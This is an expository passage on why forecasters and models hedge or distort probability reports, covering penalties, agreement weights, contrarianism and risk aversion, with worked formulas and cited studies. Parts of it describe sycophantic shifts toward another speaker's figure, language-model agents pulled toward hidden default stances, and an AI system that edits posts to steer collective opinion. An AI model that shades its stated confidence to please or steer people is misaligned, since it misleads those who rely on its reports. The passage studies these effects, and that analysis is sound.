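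The two mixtures are nearly equal in Case A but far apart for strong beliefs. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.001 and 0.5, whose geometric pool with equal weights is about 0.03; their arithmetic mean is 0.25. An engineer with λ = 1 who thinks an accident has a 0.1% chance would therefore report about 3% under the geometric form and 25% under the arithmetic form. An agent who is certain still reports certainty under the geometric form but reports something weaker under the arithmetic form.

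The geometric mixture suits an agent that answers "worn" or "sound" at random and controls the probability r of each answer. Suppose its reward is the logarithm of its belief in the answer it gives, plus (1 + λ) times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives a general result which implies that the agent should choose each answer with probability proportional to its belief raised to the power 1/(1 + λ). This is the geometric mixture with the anchor at one half. KL penalties in language model training have this form. A forecaster paid by the log score has no reason to use the geometric mixture, because his accuracy term is KL(b‖r), with the belief first.

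### A bonus for entropy

A forecaster paid by the log score can still face a penalty with the report first, λKL(r‖a). With the anchor at one half, this divergence equals log 2 − H(r), where

H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

is the entropy of the report. It is highest at one half and zero at certainty, so penalizing the divergence amounts to paying a bonus for entropy. The engineer minimizes

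−b log r − (1 − b) log(1 − r) − λH(r).

The derivative is (r − b)/(r(1 − r)) + λ log-odds(r). Setting it to zero and rearranging gives

b = r + λr(1 − r) × log-odds(r).

The formula gives the belief for any report, so the report for a given belief has to be found numerically. With λ = 0.5, a belief of 0.72 gives a report of 0.650. If the agent is certain, b = 1 and the equation reduces to λr × log-odds(r) = 1, which gives a report of 0.90 at λ = 0.5 and 0.78 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, reporting 1 would lose him at most 0.35 in entropy bonus, since entropy can't exceed log 2. He still reports less than 1 because entropy falls at an unbounded rate as the report approaches 1, while his log score improves at only a finite rate.

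The table compares the penalties with the anchor at one half and, for all but the cap, λ = 0.5. The same λ can make one penalty more severe than another, so the pattern down each column matters more than differences across a row.

| Belief | Quadratic, or arithmetic mixture | Absolute | Cap at 0.65 | Geometric mixture | Log score with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
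| 0.72 | 0.647 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.650 |
| 0.95 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.877 | 0.838 |
| 0.999 | 0.833 | 0.749 | 0.650 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 1 | 0.902 |

In machine learning the entropy bonus is called the *confidence penalty*. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) took it from reinforcement learning, where rewarding entropy keeps a system exploring. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, they used it to train networks that classify images or predict words. They wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a network becomes nearly certain about its training examples and does worse on new ones. On a standard word-prediction test, the penalty reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 78.4 to 74.7. On handwritten digits it reduced the error rate from 1.28% to 1.17%, a small gain given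 an uncertainty of about 0.06 points on each figure.

Pereyra and colleagues compared the penalty with *label smoothing*, an older method that trains a network on softened labels. If the original label puts all its weight on "cat", the softened label might put 90% on "cat" and spread the other 10% evenly over all the labels. This is the arithmetic mixture with a uniform anchor, and a softening of 10% corresponds to λ = 0.11. They showed that the two methods differ in the direction of the KL divergence. They also tried an anchor based on how common each word is, which lowered perplexity only slightly, from 76.6 with the uniform anchor to 76.3.

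Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, built a family of penalties with these two at its ends. They found that all of them could give similar results in translation and summarization once the weight for each was tuned. They still advise against label smoothing, because its penalty is infinite if the model gives any output a probability of exactly zero, and a language model should be able to rule out an ungrammatical sentence.

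Pereyra and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty only when entropy falls below a threshold. For a yes-or-no claim, this works as a softened cap on reports. With λ = 0.5 and the threshold at the entropy of a 0.65 report, an agent reports beliefs between 0.5 and 0.65 honestly. It reports 0.65 for any belief from 0.65 to just over 0.72, and for stronger beliefs it gives the same report as under the ordinary confidence penalty.

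### Why the penalized score is not proper

A score is proper only if the honest report is always a best one. Under the quadratic penalty with λ = 0.5, the engineer's expected loss is 0.024 above the unavoidable minimum if he reports his belief of 0.72, and 0.016 above it if he reports 0.647. The penalized score is therefore not proper. The other penalties also make the score improper, although under each of them some beliefs are still best reported honestly, such as a belief exactly at the anchor.

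The Brier score already contains a penalty for extremity. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) writes it as the sum of the squares of the stated probabilities, minus twice the probability given to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no claim, the sum of squares is

r² + (1 − r)² = ½ + 2(r − ½)²,

which grows with the report's distance from one half. If this term were missing, the score would be linear and the engineer would do best to claim certainty. At its usual weight it exactly offsets that temptation, and he reports 0.72. An employer who adds λ = 0.5 increases the existing penalty by half and gets 0.647.

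The same constraint applies more widely. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) considers scores with two parts, one that depends on the probability given to the actual outcome and one that depends only on the report. Only one family of such scores is proper, and within it the first part determines the second, apart from a constant, so adding a separate penalty for extreme reports would make the score improper.

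Someone who mainly fears overclaiming can choose a different proper score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study rewards for language models that answer a question and state their confidence, c. One of their schemes gives c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If a model has a 0.72 chance of being right, reporting 0.72 maximizes its expected reward. Claiming 0.92 lowers that reward by 0.151, while claiming 0.52 lowers it by only 0.049. Under the Brier score, each misstatement would lower it by 0.04. In experiments, models trained under rewards of this kind tended to be less confident than those trained under rewards that punish underclaiming more. In theory, all the models should have learned to report honestly, but training rarely reaches the theoretical optimum, and the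 reward influences which errors remain.

### Working back to the belief

A reader who knows the rule behind a hedged report r can recover the belief b. For the quadratic penalty, a reader who knows λ and the anchor a can calculate b = (1 + λ)r − λa, which turns the engineer's report of 0.647 back into 0.72. The geometric mixture has the same inverse with log-odds in place of probabilities, and the equation for the entropy bonus already gives b in terms of r.

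The absolute penalty and the cap destroy information. When the engineer reports 0.50 under an absolute penalty with λ = 0.5, the reader learns only that his belief is between 0.25 and 0.75. A report of 0.70 under the same penalty can come only from a belief of 0.95. Under a cap at 0.65, a report of 0.60 matches his belief, but a report of 0.65 could come from any belief from 0.65 to 1.

Even when a report is invertible, the reader must know the exact rule to recover the belief behind it. If she thinks the engineer's 0.647 came from an anchor of 0.30, not 0.50, she will infer a belief of 0.82. Rounding also causes larger errors after shrinkage, because inversion magnifies them. With λ = 0.5 in the geometric form, reports of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to beliefs of 0.997 and 0.999, with about a third as much doubt in the second.

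Some training losses distort confidence without an explicit penalty. The *focal loss*, devised for detecting objects in images, multiplies the log loss by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the probability given to the correct label, so a network gains less from becoming more confident in a right answer. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that with two labels and any γ above zero, the best report is always less confident than the true probability, unless the true probability is 0, one half or 1. With γ = 1, a true probability of 0.72 leads to a report of 0.63. They also derived an exact inverse, which recovers the true probability from the report r. For γ = 1, it is h(r)/(h(r) + h(1 − r)), where h(v) = v/(1 − v − v log v), and it converts 0.63 back to 0.72. No such inverse exists for the hinge loss, another common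 training objective.

The inverse assumes that the network has learned the report that minimizes the loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the inverse greatly improved calibration on a dataset of house numbers but worsened calibration on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of everyday images. They attribute the failure to overfitted networks whose confidence was already too high.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found a more serious failure. Label smoothing lowered a network's top score more when its answer was likely to be right than when it was likely to be wrong, which made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In theory, smoothing shrinks all confidence by the same rule, so the network's surest answers should still be its surest. The researchers tested networks that may decline to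 classify an image when unsure. When they allowed an error rate of only 1% on a large image benchmark, the networks trained with label smoothing had to decline almost every image. Rescaling the scores after training largely fixed the problem.

### Costly errors and overconfident beliefs

One argument for a penalty is that errors at the extremes can be especially harmful. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) gives the example that a forecast overstating the probability of extreme inflation may start a panic, as buyers rush to spend before prices rise. Its remedy, however, is the log score, which is proper. When two forecasts err by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score gives a better score to the one with more entropy, whereas the spherical score, also proper, gives a better score to the one with less.

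Ordinarily, the costs of errors should be accounted for in the decision rather than in the report. Suppose a manager loses four times as much by replacing a sound bearing as by leaving a worn one in place. She should replace a bearing when the probability of wear is above 0.80. If the engineer shrinks his reports toward one half with λ = 0.5, he will say 0.80 only when he believes 0.95, so she will leave in place bearings that he thinks are 90% likely to be worn. Her threshold already accounts for the cost of a false alarm, so adding the penalty counts that cost twice.

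A second manager is more afraid of breakdowns and replaces a bearing when the probability is above 0.20. The same shrinkage makes her act too quickly, replacing bearings that the engineer thinks are only 10% likely to be worn. No single shrunken report can serve both managers as an honest one would.

The costs can also enter the score without making it improper. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows that almost any decision problem can be turned into a proper scoring rule. If the engineer had to pay whatever the first manager loses by acting on his report, he would have no reason to misstate his belief. He would also have no reason to be precise, because all reports above 0.80 lead to the same action.

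This reply doesn't fully answer the inflation example. If even an accurate figure would cause a panic, the harm comes from publishing it, and no proper score removes the reason to understate it. Adding a penalty would then mean deliberately misleading the public, and it would work only on readers who didn't know about the penalty.

The second argument is that many people and models are overconfident. Suppose that when the engineer is 95% sure, he is right only 80% of the time. A quadratic penalty with λ = 0.5 turns his 0.95 into 0.80, and his average Brier loss on such claims falls from 0.1825 to 0.16. For a colleague whose 95% claims come true 95% of the time, the same penalty would raise the average loss by 0.0225, exactly as much as it lowers the engineer's. The penalty helps only if its weight happens to match the error. Someone who knows the engineer's record well enough to choose that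 weight could show him the record instead. He would then believe 0.80, and the penalty, if still applied, would lower his report to 0.70.

Neural networks provide the best evidence for this argument, because they are often overconfident and no one can correct them by showing them their record. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing brought confidence closer to accuracy in both image recognition and translation, but worsened log scores in translation. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) argues that label smoothing works only by reducing the confidence of every prediction. Similarly, Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that where the focal loss helps, its underconfidence may be cancelling the network's overconfidence. In their experiments with standard training, the best strength of the focal loss increased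 as the networks became more complex or the training data scarcer.

A penalty during training also changes what the network learns, so it is closer to a prior than to a rule about reporting. In the earlier estimate of the share of worn bearings in a whole plant, the engineer combined a prior share of 0.30, weighted as 10 bearings, with a share of 0.95 in a sample of 20 to get 0.73. The quadratic formula gives the same answer with 0.95 in place of the belief, an anchor of 0.30 and λ = 10/20. The engineer was updating honestly, because the weight on 0.30 reflected what he knew about bearings. If he had already believed 0.95 and reported 0.73 to avoid alarming his employer, he would have been hedging.

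## When the reply moves toward or away from the input

A penalty for extreme reports leaves the technician out. If the engineer also dislikes contradicting her, his reply depends directly on the figure she states, as well as on the evidence behind it. A simple way to combine these motives is to give each one a squared distance, so that he minimizes

(r − b)² + λ(r − a)² + μ(r − u)².

The new last term is the cost of disagreeing with the input, and μ is the agreement weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives

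r = (b + λa + μu)/(1 + λ + μ),

which is a weighted average of the belief, the anchor and the input. In Case A, with no extremity penalty and μ = 0.5, the engineer replies (0.72 + 0.5 × 0.95)/1.5, or 0.797. The 0.077 by which this exceeds his honest belief is sycophancy.

The three-term cost is an illustration, not an established law of how people reply, but its parts have long been used to study how opinions spread through groups. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces his opinion with a weighted average of his own and other people's, and under mild conditions everyone ends up agreeing. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) let the conditions that formed each person's initial opinion keep influencing him, so disagreement can last. If one of two people listens and the other doesn't, the listener's opinion moves by a fixed share of the initial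 gap between them. The engineer's reply has the same property when λ = 0, because it moves μ/(1 + μ) of the way from his belief to the input.

In *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012), Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren observed that a person who averages in Friedkin and Johnsen's way acts exactly as if he were minimizing a cost function, the sum of the squared distances from his stated opinion to his own internal opinion and to each neighbour's stated opinion. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) uses a similar cost function for "stubborn" agents, who keep giving weight to their initial opinions. Neither function penalizes extremity separately. But Bindel and colleagues allow for neighbours who never change their minds, such as a newspaper with a fixed political line, and an anchor has the same mathematical effect as such a neighbour.

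### Movement from the prior

Suppose for now that the engineer has no wish to agree, so μ = 0. Subtracting the prior from his reply gives

r − m = ((b − m) − λ(m − a))/(1 + λ).

When the input is above the prior, the reply therefore exceeds the prior only if b − m is greater than λ(m − a). The evidence has to raise the belief by more than the penalty lowers the reply, and the penalty lowers the reply more when the prior is far above the anchor.

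With the anchor at one half, the condition always holds in Case A. The prior of 0.30 is below the anchor, so the penalty and the evidence both raise the reply. In Case B the prior of 0.80 is 0.30 above the anchor, and the reading raises the belief by only 0.089, to 0.889, so the condition fails for any λ above 0.296. With λ = 1, the engineer replies (0.889 + 0.5)/2, or 0.694, which is below his prior even though his belief has risen. A colleague who knew his prior would probably conclude that the reading had made him doubt the fault, or that he was trying to contradict the technician.

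As λ grows from zero, the reply moves in a straight line from the belief toward the anchor. Suppose the belief lies between the prior and the input. If the anchor does too, the reply stays between them for every λ. Otherwise, a large enough λ takes the reply outside that interval. In Case A, the anchor of one half is between 0.30 and 0.95, so no penalty of this form can push the reply outside. In Case B, one half is below both the prior and the input, so a large enough λ pushes the reply below both.

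The reply can also leave the interval on the other side. Suppose the engineer gives a rare fault a probability of 0.10, the technician says 0.20, and he revises his estimate to 0.15 after weighing her evidence. With λ = 1 and the anchor at one half, he replies 0.325. He sounds more alarmed than the technician, although he believes the fault is less likely than she says. This happens even though the penalty was meant to discourage strong claims.

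These results assume that the evidence moves the belief toward the input. If the source is wrong more often than chance, b − m changes sign, and the reply may fall below the prior even without a penalty.

### Movement from the baseline reply

The baseline reply is what the engineer would say with no input, and the penalty affects it too. It is (m + λa)/(1 + λ), or 0.65 in Case B with λ = 1. His reply of 0.694 is closer to the technician's 0.95 than this baseline is, but farther from it than his prior of 0.80, so whether he moves toward or away from her depends on which starting point is used.

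Subtracting the baseline from the reply removes the anchor altogether:

r − baseline = (b − m)/(1 + λ).

When μ = 0, the reply therefore always moves from the baseline in the same direction as the belief, whatever the anchor and the weight, and the penalty only makes the movement smaller. To find out how hearing the technician changed the engineer's reply, an observer should compare the reply with the baseline. Comparing it with the prior mixes her effect with that of a penalty he faced before she spoke. An experimenter could easily make this mistake by asking for the prior in private, where a strong claim carries no penalty, and for the reply in front of the employer.

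Even when measured from the baseline, a reply that moves in the direction of the evidence may not end closer to the input. In the rare-fault example, the engineer's baseline reply is 0.30, already above the technician's 0.20. Her evidence raises his reply to 0.325, so his statement moves further from hers even though his belief moves closer.

### When hedging and agreement cancel

Restoring the agreement term changes the condition for a reply above the prior to

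(b − m) + λ(a − m) + μ(u − m) > 0.

In Case B with λ = 1, an agreement weight above 1.41 would lift the engineer's reply back over 0.80. Agreement can thus hide a penalty, and in Case A it hides one almost perfectly. With λ = μ = 0.5 he replies

(0.72 + 0.25 + 0.475)/2 = 0.7225,

against an honest belief of 0.72. The difference adds about 0.000006 to his expected Brier loss. Yet the penalty alone would have made him say 0.647, and the wish to agree alone would have made him say 0.797.

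The two distortions cancel exactly when λ(b − a) = μ(u − b). In Case A the belief is 0.22 above the anchor and 0.23 below the input, so nearly equal weights make them cancel. Bindel and colleagues show that several fixed opinions acting on one person are equivalent to a single opinion at their weighted average, whose weight is the sum of theirs. With equal weights, the anchor and the input in Case A act as a single opinion of 0.725, which is close to what the engineer believes, so the size of the weights hardly matters here. With λ = μ = 10 he would still say 0.725, although his belief would have a weight of only 1 in 21.

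The coincidence disappears when the evidence changes. If the vibration sensor turns out to be broken, its reading is uninformative and his belief stays at 0.30, but with both weights at 0.5 he replies 0.51. In Case B the same weights give 0.807, eight points below his belief, and the two distortions would cancel exactly only if the agreement weight were 6.4 times the penalty weight. One accurate reply is therefore poor evidence of honesty, and an observer would have to vary the evidence and the input separately to find both distortions.

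Removing only one of them can also make the reply less accurate. If an employer got the engineer to stop deferring but left the penalty in place, the engineer's reply in Case A would fall from 0.7225 to 0.647.

### Contrarian agents

A negative μ describes someone who likes to differ. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) includes such people in a model where everyone has a true opinion and a stated one. Each person weighs the discomfort of misstating his own opinion against a wish to match the opinion he hears from his group. His stated opinion is (1 − δ) times his true opinion plus δ times the group's, where δ is his degree of conformity. This is the three-term reply without the extremity penalty, with δ = μ/(1 + μ). When δ is negative, he overstates his difference from the group.

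In Case A, a contrarian engineer with μ = −0.25 and no extremity penalty replies (0.72 − 0.2375)/0.75, or 0.643. An engineer who has no wish to differ but faces an extremity penalty with λ = 0.5 gives almost the same reply, 0.647. If the technician had claimed only 0.50 from the same reading, the hedging engineer would still reply 0.647, but the contrarian would reply 0.793.

Both replies in Case A are above the prior of 0.30, so even the contrarian has moved from his prior toward the technician. μ would have to be below −0.646 for him to respond to evidence of a worn bearing by claiming that wear is less likely than he previously thought.

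The problem has no solution if the agent is too contrarian. The agent minimizes a parabola in r whose squared term has the coefficient 1 + λ + μ, so a minimum exists only if μ is greater than −(1 + λ). Below that limit the parabola opens downward, and on an unlimited scale the agent could always do better by moving further from the input. An extremity penalty allows more contrarian weights because it counteracts the incentive to keep moving away.

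A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so the engineer always has a best reply, though it may be absurd. With λ = 0 in Case A, the formula reaches 0 at μ = −0.758, well before the limit of −1. At any lower μ, his best reply is to declare the bearing certainly sound. Buechel and colleagues restrict δ to values above −1, which means μ above −0.5. At that bound, the agent's stated opinion is as far from his true opinion as the group's opinion is, but on the opposite side.

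### The conditions on the log-odds scale

An agent may instead measure extremity and disagreement in log-odds. If he replaces every probability in the three squared terms with its log-odds, the log-odds of his best reply are a weighted average of the corresponding log-odds, with the same weights as before. This extends the geometric mixture to three components. The order of the quantities stays the same because log-odds increase with probability, but the distances between them change.

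The table covers an input above the prior.

| Condition | Outcome | On the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 and b − m > λ(m − a) | Reply above the prior | Same form, different limit on λ |
| μ = 0, with b and a both between m and u | Reply between prior and input for every λ | Unchanged |
| μ = 0 and b > m | Reply above the baseline reply | Unchanged |
| λ(b − a) = μ(u − b) | Reply equals the honest belief | Same form, different weights |
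| −(1 + λ) < μ < 0 | One best reply, further from the input than with μ = 0 | Same limit, but the reply never reaches 0 or 1 |
| μ < −(1 + λ) | No best reply on an unlimited scale | Unchanged |

The condition in the top row is simpler on the log-odds scale, where the change in belief is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With the anchor at one half, the reply exceeds the prior only if the likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds raised to the power λ. In Case B the ratio is 2 and the prior odds are 4, so λ must be below 0.5, compared with 0.296 on the probability scale. With λ = 1, the reading moves the reply from a baseline of 0.667 to 0.739. In log-odds, this shift is half the logarithm of 2, and it would be the same from any other prior.

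On the log-odds scale, the near-cancellation in Case A disappears. With λ = μ = 0.5, the engineer replies 0.770, five points above his belief, because 0.72 is about twice as far from 0.95 as from 0.5 in log-odds. His reply is also more sensitive to exaggeration. If the technician says 0.99 instead of 0.95 on the same evidence, the engineer's reply rises by one point, to 0.7325, with the probability scale, but by more than six points, to 0.835, with the log-odds scale. A claim of complete certainty has infinite log-odds, so even the slightest wish to agree would make the engineer reply with complete certainty too.

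### When the exchange continues

So far the technician has stated a figure and kept to it. Suppose instead that she also cares about agreement, and that both have μ = 1, no extremity penalty, and fixed beliefs of 0.72 and 0.95. If they keep adjusting to each other's latest statement, they settle at 0.797 and 0.873. If she had kept to her figure, he would have moved to 0.835. Bindel and colleagues prove that such adjustment always leads to a single equilibrium, in which nobody can lower their own cost by changing only their own statement.

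The equilibrium isn't the best outcome for the group, because a person who sticks to his opinion ignores the discomfort he causes others. When neighbours influence each other equally, the total discomfort at equilibrium is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible total. When influence is one-way, this ratio has no upper limit. For example, if a crowd attends to a celebrity who ignores it, the crowd's members end up far from their own opinions, and the ratio grows with the size of the crowd.

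Contrarians may never settle, even when each has a well-defined best reply. In the model by Buechel and colleagues, people also revise their true opinions after hearing what others say. In an example where two people's opinions start at 0 and 100, the opinions converge when both people have δ = −0.6 and swing ever more widely when both have δ = −0.75.

Researchers have begun to fit models of this family to conversations between language models. Ordinary averaging can't produce an opinion outside the range of the opinions being averaged. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models do produce such opinions, which rules out both DeGroot's model and Friedkin and Johnsen's as descriptions of them. An anchor that no participant has stated would be enough to explain these replies. In Case B, such an anchor is why 0.694 falls outside the range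 from 0.80 to 0.95. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) similarly adds bias terms that don't depend on the agents' initial opinions.

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) is the closest test of the three-term idea. The researchers paired agents running on the same language model, using six models in all, and assigned them opposing or matching opinions on twelve topics. The agents argued for five rounds and rated their opinions from −2 to 2 after each round. The researchers modelled each change of opinion as a sum of pulls, each proportional to the distance from a target and weakening over time. One target was the other agent's opinion. Another was a default stance for the topic, which often matched the opinion the model gave without an assigned one. In every language model,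 the default stance explained the most opinion change on its own. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the other agent's pull tended to be at least as strong as the default stance's, though partly because these models changed their opinions so little that all the pulls were small.

Brockers and colleagues also estimated an "agreement bias", a tendency to answer "agree" to whatever statement the question contains, by asking about each statement and its negation. The bias was strong in Llama, negative in Qwen and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. It is different from the agreement weight μ, whose counterpart is part of the pull toward the other agent. That pull combines the force of the other agent's arguments with any tendency to please, without separating the two. The models were small or inexpensive, and the researchers leave open whether reasoning models behave the same way.

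A good fit to an averaging model is weaker evidence than it appears. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) finds that most of the models it tested, with the exception of Mistral Large, largely follow Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. But the prompt for that comparison invited the agents to consider their initial beliefs, which is what distinguishes the rule from DeGroot's. A good fit also doesn't show whether the movement occurs in the agent's belief or only in its reply. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) derives the same kind of step, with one pull toward the evidence and one toward the initial stance, but there the step changes the agent's belief before the agent says anything.

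Repetition can also enlarge an anchor's effect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI system edits every post, moving its opinion part of the way toward the system's own neutral point. When all users are equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the average opinion rises if the neutral point is above the users' average initial opinion and falls if it is below. If users put a weight of 0.3 on their initial opinions and each edit covers a fifth of the distance to the neutral point, the final shift is about 1.6 times the shift from editing everyone's initial opinion once. In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with editing effects estimated from a language model, the ratio reached 8.9.

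## Risk aversion as a source of hedging

So far the engineer has hedged because strong claims are penalized. He may also hedge without such a penalty if he dislikes risk and his employer pays him by a proper score. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who hedges for this reason. He believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 but reports 0.5. An investor pays him 100(1 − (r − x)²) for a forecast r, where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If he reports his belief, he gets 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, so he expects 81.25 on average. If he reports 0.5, he gets 75 either way. If he is cautious enough, he prefers the certain 75.

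A report between the two will suit him better than either. If he reports 0.63, for example, he gets either 86.31 or 60.31, which averages 79.81. He gives up 1.44 of expected pay, and the gap between his good and bad outcomes shrinks from 50 to 26. The first small steps away from the honest report barely reduce his expected pay, but each step of the same size narrows the gap by the same amount.

### How far the report moves

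Economists model risk aversion with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Liu and Saona use exponential utility, −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and θ measures risk aversion. If payments are scaled so that the largest is 1, someone with θ = 2 values a 50% chance of receiving 1 as much as a certain payment of 0.28.

Suppose the engineer's pay is 1 − (r − x)² and his belief is b. Maximizing his expected utility means minimizing

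b e^(−θ(1 − (1 − r)²)) + (1 − b) e^(−θ(1 − r²)).

Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling common factors gives

b(1 − r) e^(θ(1 − r)²) = (1 − b) r e^(θr²).

Since r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log-odds(b) = log-odds(r) + θ(2r − 1).

The last term is θ times the gap between the two payments. In Case A, with θ = 2, the engineer believes the probability is 0.72 but reports 0.617.

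| Belief | Report at θ = 0.5 | Report at θ = 2 | Report at θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| 0.72 | 0.682 | 0.617 | 0.547 |
| 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.646 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.832 |

For beliefs near one half, risk aversion has almost the same effect as a quadratic penalty with λ = θ/2. The effects differ for strong beliefs: a quadratic penalty with λ = 1 turns 0.999 into 0.75, whereas the risk-averse engineer with θ = 2 reports 0.993. The gap between the payments can't exceed 1, so his reported log-odds are never more than θ away from the log-odds of his belief. If he is certain, he faces no risk and reports certainty.

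A risk-averse forecaster with exponential utility who is paid by the log score reports exactly the geometric mixture, with the anchor at one half and λ = θ. A risk-neutral forecaster paid by the same score has no reason to use this mixture.

The basic result comes from Winkler and Murphy's *Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (1970). According to Carvalho's *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (2015), they studied the quadratic score with particular utility functions and found that risk-averse agents report close to a uniform distribution, while risk-seeking agents report a very sharp one. In the formula above, for example, a risk-seeking engineer with θ = −1 reports 0.83 when his belief is 0.72. Armantier and Treich's *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010) extended the result to every risk-averse utility function and every proper score that pays the same for either outcome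 when the report is one half. It also proved that greater risk aversion always brings the report closer to one half, and that a stronger belief always produces a higher report, so a reader who knew the engineer's utility function could recover his belief from his report.

Higher pay can make the hedging worse. Because θ depends on the unit of money, quadrupling every payment turns θ = 2 into θ = 8, and the engineer's report falls from 0.617 to 0.547. Armantier and Treich show that the effect of higher pay depends on how relative risk aversion, which describes a person's attitude to gambles over a proportion of his income, changes with income. If it rises with income, as under exponential utility, higher pay brings reports closer to one half. If it is constant, the size of the payment makes no difference, and if it falls, higher pay makes reports more honest.

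### A stake in the event

One half is the safe report only if the engineer's other income doesn't depend on the bearing. Suppose he also receives a bonus Δ if it is worn, perhaps because he gets the repair contract. The gap between his two incomes becomes 2r − 1 + Δ, so

log-odds(b) = log-odds(r) + θ(2r − 1 + Δ).

With θ = 2 and a bonus of half the top payment, a forecaster whose belief is 0.72 reports 0.49. He uses the score as insurance, because a lower report pays him more when he gets no bonus. The anchor is now 0.25, the report at which his total income is the same for either outcome.

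If a worn bearing instead costs him half the top payment, the anchor is 0.75 and he reports 0.73. This is above his honest belief and closer to the technician's 0.95, so an observer who knew his belief might mistake it for an attempt to please her. But with the same potential loss and his prior of 0.30, he would have reported 0.52 before hearing from her. Her opinion therefore moved his report by only 0.21, about half as far as it moved his belief.

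Hedging can also remove the belief from the report entirely. Suppose the engineer may bet up to half the top payment, at even odds, that the bearing is worn. Armantier and Treich's analysis implies that, with θ = 2, he reports exactly 0.50 for any belief between 0.50 and 0.88. If his belief is 0.72, he bets 0.24 of the top payment and reports 0.50. He expresses his opinion through the bet, and the score compensates him if he loses. For a bet that wins k times the amount staked, the corresponding report is 1/(1 + k).

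### Evidence from experiments

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in 2009. Their 301 participants, all current or former university students, considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments. The researchers had calculated these pairs from the quadratic score but did not mention probabilities to the participants. In the ordinary treatment, the top payment was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Some groups were offered ten times as much, some imagined those larger payments but received a flat fee, and some received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. Two further groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event.

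The researchers fitted a curve relating reports to true probabilities. In the table, the crossing point is the true probability at which people's reports are correct. The slope at that point would be 1 if people reported every probability correctly and 0 if their reports near it did not change with the true probability. The figures are for the simplest dice events.

| Treatment | Slope | Crossing point | Predicted crossing point |
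|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 0.736 | 0.480 | 0.50 |
| Tenfold pay | 0.289 | 0.501 | 0.50 |
| Imagined tenfold pay | 0.901 | 0.499 | no prediction |
| Small bonus | 0.622 | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| Large bonus | 0.518 | 0.393 | none: always too low |
| Bet that doubles the stake | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.50 |
| Bet that quadruples the stake | 0.499 | 0.402 | 0.25 |

Exponential utility fits the effect of tenfold pay fairly well. A slope of 0.736 implies a θ of about 0.72, and multiplying that by ten predicts a slope of 0.22. The observed slope was 0.29. The top payment under tenfold pay slightly exceeded a graduate's average monthly starting salary, so risk aversion may matter less in experiments that pay a few dollars. Reports were least biased when pay was imagined, but they were also noisier. Participants put neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order about 1.7 times per series of ten events,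 compared with 1.1 times under ordinary pay.

Bonuses and bets lowered reports of likely events, as the theory predicts, but not by as much. Participants also bet something on unlikely events and did not bet all their money on likely ones. They seem to have insured themselves only partly.

One result doesn't fit expected utility. When an event concerned the sum of the two dice, which made its probability harder to work out, the slope under ordinary pay fell from 0.74 to about 0.49, although the true probabilities and the payments were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treated hard calculations as ambiguous and disliked the ambiguity. Some of the drop may also have come from honest reports. People who know they calculate badly have reason to rely less on their answers, so their beliefs may stay closer to one half.

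In many economic experiments, participants play a game and are also paid for predicting how others will play it. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) tested whether participants use these predictions as insurance. In the first experiment, a participant could take a safe payoff of 10 or cooperate, which paid 14 if a partner cooperated in return and 7 if not. Each also guessed how many of nine others would cooperate in return. A participant who cooperated could insure against being exploited by guessing low. One group of 30 was paid for both tasks. A second group of 30 was paid for only one task, chosen at random, so neither task could compensate for the other. There was no sign of hedging. When both tasks paid, 16 people cooperated and their average guess was 6.13. In the other group, 17 cooperated and their average guess was 6.18.

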